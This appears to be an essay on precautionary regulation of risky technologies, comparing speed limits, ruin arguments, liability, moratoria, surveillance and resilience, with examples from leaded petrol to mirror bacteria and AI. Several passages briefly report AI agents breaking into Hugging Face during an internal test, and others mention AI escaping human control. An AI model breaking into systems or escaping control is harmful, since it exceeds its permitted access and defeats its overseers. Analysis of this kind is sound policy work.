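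Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an *adaptive speed limit* for a regulator who does not know exactly what the firm knows or how willing it is to take risks. The regulator works out how fast she would scale the technology if she ran it herself with only her own information, and uses that as a ceiling on the firm. The firm may never exceed the ceiling, and it pays nothing while it complies. The ceiling can rise faster after good news and may stop rising after bad news.

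Their first theorem shows that no other tax or rule gives society a better guarantee than the speed limit, where the guarantee is the expected result for society if the firm's knowledge and preferences are the least favourable possible. No policy can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by running the technology herself, because the firm may know nothing that she doesn't. The rest of the proof shows that the speed limit never does worse than this. A firm that stays below the limit must have a reason, such as private bad news or the expectation of learning more soon. Since the firm is more willing to gamble than society is, society should also turn down any gamble that the firm turns down.

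The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to her policy. If she also paid the firm a bonus for reaching the ceiling, she could give the same guarantee, but she would later want to drop the bonus so that the firm felt free to stop early. A firm that expects the rules to change may also act to influence the change. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology can have only a finite number of sizes, the speed limit is the only one of the policies with the best guarantee that the regulator never has reason to replace.

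These results are strong because they hold even when the regulator knows little about the firm, but she still needs a reasonable estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful and how much damage it would do. A regulator in 1926 who was nearly certain that leaded petrol was harmless would have set a very high ceiling. The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out races between rivals. It assumes that the regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the limit. The break-in at Hugging Face began in an internal test, which a ceiling on public use would not have covered.

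Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider cases where people can use the time spent waiting to make a bad technology safe, for instance by developing a vaccine or researching AI safety. Waiting then has a second benefit, and an adjusted speed limit is still the best policy. They are not calling for an immediate halt to AI, and in June 2026 they wrote that the pause in large AI experiments proposed in a 2023 open letter looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not done significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The damage was limited, so the break-in does not prove them wrong, but it shows how quickly such evidence can go out of date.

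### The risk of ruin

The risk theorists Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that comparing expected values is the wrong way to treat *ruin*, a loss from which nobody can recover. In such a comparison, a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite loss. But a gambler who loses all his money can't go on playing, however good the next bet would have been.

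Their main argument is about repetition. Somebody who accepts a one in 10,000 risk of ruin because it is small has the same reason to accept the next one. If people take such a risk 10,000 times, their chance of surviving is:

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If an action carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of total ruin each time it is taken, the chance of surviving it 50,000 times is less than 1 per cent. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

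The arithmetic is correct if the risk stays constant, but if the risk falls fast enough from one exposure to the next, ruin may never happen.

| Risk at each exposure | Chance of surviving 10,000 exposures | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 20,000, 1 in 30,000 and so on | 99.9% | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000, halving each time | 99.98% | 99.98% |

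People have a chance of surviving forever only if all the risks add up to a finite total. In the middle row the total is infinite, so ruin is mathematically certain, but the risks add up so slowly that the chance of survival would not drop to 37 per cent until the number of exposures was more than 4,000 digits long.

The calculation also assumes that the risk from each exposure is independent of the others. This is roughly true of nuclear deterrence, where a new crisis or false alarm can come every year. It is much less true of a collider, because the laws of physics are the same in every run. If the first few runs do not destroy the Earth, the rest are almost certainly safe. So if there is a one in 10,000 chance that the laws of physics make a particular kind of collision fatal, repeating that collision 10,000 times carries a total risk of about one in 10,000, not 63 per cent.

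Refusing every risky technology would not remove the danger of ruin either. An asteroid could still hit the Earth, and by the same arithmetic, a constant yearly risk of that makes disaster certain in the end. A technology that could deflect asteroids might reduce the total risk even if it carried some risk of its own. Limiting the total therefore makes more sense than forbidding every contribution to it. For example, a society that wanted a 99 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 independent exposures would have to keep the risk of each to about one in a million, which is far stricter than one in 10,000 but still above zero.

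### Infinite costs

Taleb and colleagues also argue that the harm of ruin is infinite because it lasts for all future time. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They therefore think that weighing harms against benefits makes no sense when ruin is possible.

Treating ruin as an infinite loss would forbid almost everything, because nobody can show that the probability of ruin is exactly zero for a new drug, a new road or a decision to do nothing. If every choice has an infinite expected loss, expected loss can't be used to choose between them. The harm may also be finite, since the Earth will not stay habitable forever and even Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives is finite.

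Taleb and colleagues reply that ordinary risks do not belong in this category. A pedestrian who is run over does not cause everyone else to be run over, and other people may even become more careful. They also argue that some probabilities are practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years. The pedestrian argument is good, but the survival argument is weaker because it has the same survivorship bias that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the safety argument for colliders. "Practically zero" is also not low enough if the harm is infinite. To avoid banning everything, they need to choose a probability below which people may ignore a risk, and that choice then determines what is banned.

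The paper's argument about uncertainty does not depend on infinite harm, and is probably its most useful part. Greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely, including the worst ones, yet people who doubt the climate models often see their doubt as a reason to do less. For example, if scientists expect 3°C of warming and their errors follow a bell curve with a typical error (the standard deviation) of 0.5°C, the chance of more than 6°C is about one in a billion. If the typical error is 1°C, the chance is about one in 740. Doubling the uncertainty makes the extreme outcome more than a million times as likely, although the expected warming is the same. The argument fails if the doubters also have good evidence that the expected warming is lower.

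### Nuclear power and modified crops

Taleb and colleagues would apply their rule only to harms that could spread through a whole system and whose sizes have *fat tails*, meaning that a single event can outweigh all the others put together. Wealth has fat tails, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion, while human weight has thin tails, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. For other harms, they recommend ordinary risk management. When the rule applies, those who want to go ahead must show with near-certainty that doing so is safe.

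Taleb and colleagues treat nuclear energy and genetically modified crops differently. A reactor accident can be terrible, but scientists have studied the dangers extensively, and a small number of reactors can do only local damage. Governments can therefore weigh the harms against the benefits, although Taleb and colleagues would apply their rule to nuclear energy on a large enough scale. They would severely limit modified crops because these can cross with wild plants, and nobody could then separate the two. Farmers also grow the same few varieties over large areas, and people everywhere eat them. In the United States, almost 90 per cent of maize and 94 per cent of soya beans were genetically modified in 2014.

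Taleb and colleagues argue that the safety record of traditional crops does not carry over to genetically engineered ones. Breeders have altered crops for thousands of years, and potatoes and tomatoes spread around the world without destroying it, but traditional breeding makes small changes in many places, so a harmful variety tends to die out locally before it can spread. A genetic engineer can move a gene from a fish to a tomato in one step and sell the seeds everywhere within a few years. They add that the lack of disasters so far proves little, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

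The difference in speed is real, but it does not show that modified crops could cause ruin. A crop can be widely used without spreading uncontrollably. Maize depends on farmers to sow it, so they could stop planting a harmful variety, though genes that had already passed to wild plants would be harder to remove. Even a modified plant that did spread in the wild might do little harm. Taleb and colleagues think that analysts can recognise a threat to the whole system without knowing exactly how it would cause harm. Analysts then don't have to predict every accident, but they end up giving a vague possibility as much weight as a detailed explanation of how the harm would happen.

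The decision therefore depends almost entirely on how people classify a technology. If modified maize is like potatoes, farmers can try it and governments can correct mistakes, but if it is like mirror bacteria, even a small trial is too dangerous. The ruin argument applies much better to mirror bacteria than to maize, because scientists have described how mirror bacteria might escape their natural enemies and there is little to gain by making them. Biologists have to decide which group a new organism belongs to, because the mathematics of ruin can't settle that.

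### Weaker and stronger precaution

The rule in the ruin argument is a strict version of the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proven it. The best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is much milder. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This would have ruled out Kehoe's defence of leaded petrol. But it does not specify which measures a government should take, and "cost-effective" still requires comparing costs and benefits.

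The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed two versions of the precautionary principle that define more fully when precaution makes sense. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he bases the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle on option value. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or how likely it is, they should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. In the worked example, a regulator should be willing to give up to £20 billion of early benefits to find out the truth before deploying the technology.

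Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle recommends special precautions against the worst outcomes. His 2006 paper of the same name gives three reasons for it. The first is that people sometimes fail to appreciate how bad the expected loss from a catastrophe is. The second is that politicians tend to delay when the costs of precaution are immediate and the benefits come much later. The third is the distinction between *risk*, where people know the probabilities, and *uncertainty*, where they don't.

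A regulator can decide without probabilities by choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. In the example, the worst outcome of deploying now is a net loss of £190 billion, while the worst outcome of waiting for the research is zero, so a regulator following maximin would wait. But it would also wait if the chance of harm were one in a billion. The regulator can often do better by working out how likely the harm would have to be to change the decision, which in this case is 5 per cent. Even experts who can't agree on a probability may agree that it is well above or well below 5 per cent.

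Sunstein also points out that people mean two different things when they call a loss irreversible. They may mean that it closes off future choices, which is what option value covers, or that nothing else could make up for it. His example of the second meaning is the extinction of a species. Someone who would not accept any amount of other goods in exchange for the last blue whales may think that money is the wrong kind of compensation without thinking that the whales are infinitely valuable. That person can't use option value to decide how much to give up to save them, and Sunstein does not claim that the second meaning leads to any particular policy.

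### What caution costs

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objected that strict versions of the precautionary principle contradict themselves, because precautions have risks of their own. A country that closes its nuclear power stations as a precaution and burns coal instead replaces a small chance of a serious accident with a steady number of deaths from smoke. If the principle forbids anything that might do serious harm, it forbids both keeping the stations open and closing them. People overlook the contradiction when they think about only one of the dangers. Sunstein's own versions avoid it only if regulators also count the harms that caution causes.

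The loss of benefits from waiting can be irreversible too. Sunstein observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. If a government delays an oil project for five years, nobody can have the oil when they would otherwise have had it. That loss may matter little to most people, but delaying an effective vaccine by a year causes deaths. In the worked example, waiting is better only if the lost first-year benefit is below £20 billion. If that benefit were £30 billion, society should deploy the technology at once, even with the same 10 per cent chance of disaster.

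Taleb and colleagues give too little weight to the harm of waiting in the case of golden rice, which scientists modified to supply vitamin A. They compare using modified crops against hunger to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They also argue that safer remedies exist, such as adding vitamins to ordinary food. This is a good argument where the safer remedy reaches people, but where it doesn't, children go blind or die for lack of the vitamin, which is as permanent as any harm from the rice.

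Prevention can also use up money and materials that cannot be recovered. The OECD notes that in climate policy, both the spending on emissions cuts and the warming itself are irreversible. Option value is therefore a reason to delay as well as a reason to act, and policymakers have to compare the two. One difference is how long the consequences last. If the danger turned out to be smaller than expected, an unnecessary solar farm would still supply electricity for about thirty years before it wore out. The warming from the fuel it replaced would have lasted far longer. In this case, option value probably favors acting early, on balance.

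Some precautions would be much harder to undo than others. If later tests show that mirror bacteria are harmless, a parliament can repeal a ban on them, and biologists will have lost only time. A worldwide surveillance system built to stop anyone from making the bacteria in secret might outlast the danger, and the people who controlled it could use it to stop anyone from taking it down.

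## Which rules and institutions fit which harms

Bans and worldwide surveillance are unusual ways to govern a technology. Courts, insurers and safety inspectors deal with most industrial harms, and they do much of their work after something has gone wrong.

### When nobody can pay

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared making companies pay for the harm they do with requiring precautions beforehand. He thought the better choice depends on who knows more about the danger, whether the company could pay, whether the victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well for a bakery with a dangerous oven, because the baker knows the oven better than any official, the damage is limited, and a customer who gets burned knows whom to sue.

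Liability works badly when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a company worth £1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing £100 billion of damage. The expected damage is £100 million a year, but the owners can lose only what the company is worth, so their expected loss is £1 million. A safety system costing £10 million a year that halved the risk would prevent £50 million of expected damage but save the owners only £500,000, so they would not buy it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed this situation with a mathematical model of accidents. Shavell (2005) adds that people who can't pay for the harm they cause take up the dangerous activity too often, as well as taking too little care.

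In 1957 an American government study estimated that the worst nuclear reactor accident could do $7 billion of property damage, while private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. Congress added $500 million of public money and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, about 8 per cent of the estimated property damage.

Courts can also fail to hold companies liable for slow harms. Johns-Manville, the biggest American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of claims from people who had breathed the dust decades earlier. Those victims had a recognisable disease, but a child who lost 2 or 3 IQ points to leaded petrol could not have proved it, let alone shown whose petrol was responsible.

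If a technology caused human extinction, there would be no courts and nobody to sue. The owners would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful. But selfish owners would be no more careful than if the technology endangered only them, even though it also endangers eight billion other people.

Insurance depends on losses happening at different times. If 10,000 houses each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a year, an insurer can expect about ten fires, and the chance of more than twenty is only about 1 in 600. If there is instead a 1 in 1,000 chance that one flood destroys all 10,000 houses, the average loss is the same, but the insurer needs enough money to replace every house at once. Insurers also need to know the odds. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short 1990) cites the economist Frank Knight's point that people can insure against risk but not against uncertainty. Mirror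 bacteria would be uninsurable for both reasons, because the losses would come together and nobody knows how likely they are.

Regulation can prevent harms that a company could never pay for, but regulators often know less than the companies do. For forty years, most of what American officials knew about lead in ordinary people came from Kehoe, who worked for the leaded-gasoline industry. Shavell (1984) concludes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that societies generally do best by using both liability and regulation, because each is weak for a different reason. Making AI companies pay for break-ins would not deter a disaster that bankrupted them, but it would give them a reason to contain their models better, and that containment might also prevent something worse.

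### Keeping mistakes correctable

Regulation that follows an accident often comes late because people already depend on the technology. This is one side of Collingridge's dilemma of control. In his example, the car's design would have been easy to change in 1908, but nobody could foresee smog or leaded petrol. By the time those harms were obvious, change had become slow and expensive.

Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge wanted people to make decisions that are easy to correct, so that if they are wrong, they find out quickly, the mistake does little damage, and they can fix it cheaply. He did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. His practical advice, as Genus and Stirling describe it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, included keeping several technologies available, choosing designs that tolerate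 errors, and preferring many small units to a few huge ones. For example, a country with a thousand wind turbines can replace a faulty model a few at a time, whereas one that gets its power from three reactors of the same design can't switch them off without losing its electricity.

Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of what might go wrong. For example, someone who could not foresee smog in 1908 could not have decided how much to spend on monitoring the air. Croy recommends that developers pursue some correctable options, without requiring every technology to be correctable.

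The history of CFCs suggests that both men were partly right. Nobody choosing a refrigerant in 1928 could have predicted the damage to the ozone layer. But chemists did know that CFCs were extremely stable and that nobody could collect them once they had leaked. That was a reason to prefer a gas that broke down quickly, even though chemists didn't know what harm a lasting one might do. It is less clear how strong this reason was, because the older refrigerants were killing families in their kitchens.

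### Wildavsky's case for error

Four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, attacked the idea that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against harm. He argued that people learn by making errors, and that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and later ones become safer because people find the faults through use. People can imagine endless disasters, so guarding against all of them would use up the money and skills needed to deal with the one that nobody imagined.

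He preferred *resilience*, the capacity to absorb a harm, recover and adapt, but thought people should guard against the most likely or most dangerous harms and deal with the rest as they came. He also said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were likely to dominate the energy industry, since a country with several sources of energy can cope if one fails.

Wildavsky gave different accounts of when prevention is better. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) made an exception for conditions in which the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe. In those conditions, they argued, people have to anticipate difficulties from which they could not recover. Ten years later, in *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky still agreed that societies should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. But Short reports that the book favours prevention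 only when people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it.

The two tests lead to opposite policies for mirror bacteria. If the fears are right, nobody could recover from an established strain, so the 1978 test calls for prevention. But nobody can predict well how such a strain would behave, so the 1988 test calls for resilience. The 1978 test seems better for a harm like this, because Wildavsky's reason for tolerating errors was that people learn from them and recover.

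Wildavsky also argues in his book that a system stays safe as a whole because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. This is true of restaurants in a city, where one bankruptcy teaches the others something. But the argument depends on failures staying where they start, and non-local harms spread. Short accepts that people have to take some early risks to become safer later, but objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms without asking who gets which. He also points out that scientists discovered many hazards through careful monitoring that might not have happened if governments had been as passive as Wildavsky seemed to want.

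Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who draws on Wildavsky's work, calls his position *permissionless innovation*, meaning that people may try new things unless there is a strong reason to stop them. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), he reserves the strictest precautions for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He puts nuclear, chemical and autonomous weapons in this category, but not the great majority of AI systems, for which he prefers lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection.

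If "or" joins these features, any one of them is enough, and cars need the strictest precautions because they threaten life and limb. In R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*, Thierer joins the first five with "and". If a harm must have all five, carbon dioxide doesn't qualify because its effects are not immediate, and mirror bacteria don't qualify because nobody has shown that the harm is highly probable. Even nuclear war wouldn't qualify unless "highly probable" means probable once people use the weapons. Requiring all five would leave most of the harms that people can't correct to lawsuits and recalls, which don't work for such harms.

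### Acting beforehand

Governments have several ways of acting before a harm occurs, and each depends on conditions that many technologies don't meet.

Regulators can demand proof of safety before anyone uses a product. Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies worldwide. American law already required drug companies to show that a new drug was safe, and Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing thalidomide, kept asking for more evidence until doctors abroad identified the drug as the cause in 1961. The rule protected most American children, but the decisive evidence came from countries that had allowed the drug. Proof of safety works when a test can reveal the harm without causing it, and when somebody thinks to run that test. CFCs would probably have passed any test a regulator could have devised in 1930, because they did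 not catch fire or poison people.

Another method is to let a technology grow in stages, with rules fixed in advance about what evidence would stop it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit is a version of this. The method works only if the harm grows with the scale of the trial and somebody will actually stop. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) examined the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which set stricter safeguards for models that reach certain levels of dangerous capability. The policies included commitments to halt or withhold a model if the safeguards were not ready. But the companies wrote the rules and judged their own compliance, and Anthropic noted that it could lower a required safeguard if a rival had already passed the threshold without it. The signs that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face break-in show that a stopping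 rule is also useless if nobody notices that its condition has been met.

A *moratorium* stops an activity for a time. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA experiments worked because nearly everyone who could do them observed it, and because scientists could use a conference and later tests to decide whether to end it. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI systems, but no pause followed (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*). The AI companies were rivals, and none could be sure the others would stop.

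A moratorium can also outlast the conditions under which it was adopted. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling and to review the decision by 1990. By 1994 its scientists had worked out a cautious method for setting catch limits, but many member countries had come to oppose whaling altogether, and the moratorium is still in force. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. Governments considering a pause on mirror bacteria would need to agree beforehand what evidence would end it and who would judge that evidence.

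Controlling a scarce ingredient is easier than controlling knowledge. Bostrom points out that an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. This is a large part of why only nine countries have nuclear weapons. He suggests a similar control for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order and customers could not buy their own synthesis machines. The method fails when the ingredient becomes cheap or was never scarce. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts, and the government eventually dropped most of the restrictions.

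International inspectors need permission to look for an activity, and the activity must be large enough to find. During the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency drew up an agreement that gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet programme stayed secret for years. Some violations can be detected without access to the site. Researchers traced emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 to China by measuring the air in Korea and Japan, but a small laboratory making mirror bacteria would release nothing detectable from abroad unless the bacteria had already escaped.

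### Prevention and the police state

Bostrom's "easy nukes" story describes what happens when none of these methods works. He imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could persuade his colleagues to keep quiet only by telling them the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass, but pieces would remain for years. Bostrom thinks even the optimistic version ends with police raids on homes, paid informants and execution for owning forbidden materials.

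He concludes that a general defence against such inventions would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world, in some cases starting before the invention appeared. The defence would also have to be almost perfect. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people, and police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would miss eight.

Bostrom does not claim that his argument settles whether people should build such a system, because other considerations also count, such as the danger of permanent oppression under a world government like the one he imagined in 2002. A government able to stop every dangerous inventor could also stop every dissident. Suppose surveillance cut the chance of devastation this century from 10 to 2 per cent. It would still do more harm than good if its chance of producing a permanent tyranny were above 8 per cent, even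 if the two outcomes were equally bad. Permanent tyranny would probably be worse, because humanity could recover from losing 15 per cent of its people, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but not from a tyranny that nobody could end.

### Many small defences

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against relying on control of AI. They call nonproliferation, meaning efforts to keep a dangerous technology out of other people's hands, "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". Even with uranium as a bottleneck, limiting nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no such bottleneck, they argue, because the main techniques are public and rivals catch up with the best models within months. Restricting exports of computer chips gains little time, so a government determined to keep AI away from criminals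 would have to license models, ban the release of downloadable ones and keep extending its powers. A single breakthrough that made training cheap could still defeat these controls, and a society that had not prepared in other ways would suffer more.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen the things that attackers aim at. For years, computer programs that anyone can download have been finding security flaws faster than any human. Defenders used these programs too, and often had better access to the systems they were testing. Companies also paid outsiders to report flaws and improved how they repaired software. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, and that for a time teenagers could knock major websites offline. They now want similar help for schools, hospitals and power grids, which have far weaker defences than technology companies.

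Kapoor and Narayanan also list measures against biological attacks, including screening synthetic DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. Like Bostrom's monitoring of DNA companies, these measures control scarce inputs. So the two sides disagree less about whether to use chokepoints than about where to put them and how much freedom to give up. Bostrom's story supports the charge that controls are brittle, since his imaginary ban on nuclear physics is soon breached. But nobody can repair a city after a nuclear explosion the way engineers can repair software after an attack. Where harm can't be repaired like this, the failure of controls doesn't make resilience possible.

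Resilience is also hard to fund. Kapoor and Narayanan blame American government, in which many people can block a decision and few can carry one out, so restricting a handful of companies looks easier than helping thousands of hospitals. Mengesha's explanation is that whoever pays for resilience bears the costs while everyone shares the benefits. He wants AI companies, cloud providers and governments to file plans for responding to particular emergencies, so that they don't have to start talking in the middle of one. He thinks prevention still deserves priority against existential risks, but that even very reliable prevention will sometimes fail.

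### What resilience can absorb

A society can absorb a harm only if enough people and resources escape the damage, and if those people are free to use those resources. A society's recovery can hide permanent losses to its members. The United States absorbed the effects of leaded petrol, but the children poisoned by the lead did not recover their lost abilities.

| Harm | What resilience could do | What it could not do |
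|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using AI | Repair software and restore data from backups | Undo the theft of private data |
| Warming from carbon dioxide | Protect some coasts and develop hardier crops | Save most coral reefs or every low-lying island |
| Nuclear war | Reduce the famine | Save the people in the burning cities |
| Escaped mirror bacteria | Protect some people and farms | Protect whole ecosystems |
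| AI that people can no longer control | Help while people can still work without it | Help once it can block their recovery |
| A collider accident that destroyed the Earth | Nothing | Anything |

Preparing for famine after a nuclear war is probably the most neglected of these opportunities. Feeding eight billion people for a year at 2,100 kilocalories a day takes about 1.75 billion tonnes of grain. At $250 a tonne, that would cost about $440 billion before storage, and buying it quickly would raise the price. The cold could last ten years, but harvests would not fall to zero. A smaller reserve could therefore still save many people after one of the smaller wars between India and Pakistan that Xia and colleagues modelled. It would also help after a large volcanic eruption, and governments could sell the grain if the danger turned out to be smaller than they feared.

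### Laws that do not wait for harm

Some laws already require people to act before anyone has shown that a technology does harm. The European Union's AI Act does this for the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to be one of them. Since August 2025, developers have had to test these models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and to assess and reduce risks that could spread widely through society. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

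Druzin and colleagues complain that the Act does not directly confront the risk of human extinction. That is true of its main provisions, although the preamble mentions models that escape human control or copy themselves. A bigger limitation is that developers don't have to prove a model is safe before they release it. They must look for dangers and reduce the ones they find, so the law's effectiveness depends heavily on how well they search.

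Druzin and colleagues argue that governments are obliged to regulate AI even without scientific agreement about the danger. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, together with the human right to life. No court has applied the principle to AI in this way, and lawyers still disagree about its legal status. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to say whether it had become a general principle.

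The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty in force since 2003, requires notice to the importing country, a risk assessment and that country's consent before the first shipment of a living modified organism intended for release into the environment. The country may refuse even if the evidence of harm is uncertain. More than 170 countries and the European Union have joined, but the United States has not. The consent procedure applies only to shipments across borders and exempts organisms intended for sealed laboratories, so a laboratory that made a mirror bacterium in its own country would not need any other country's consent.
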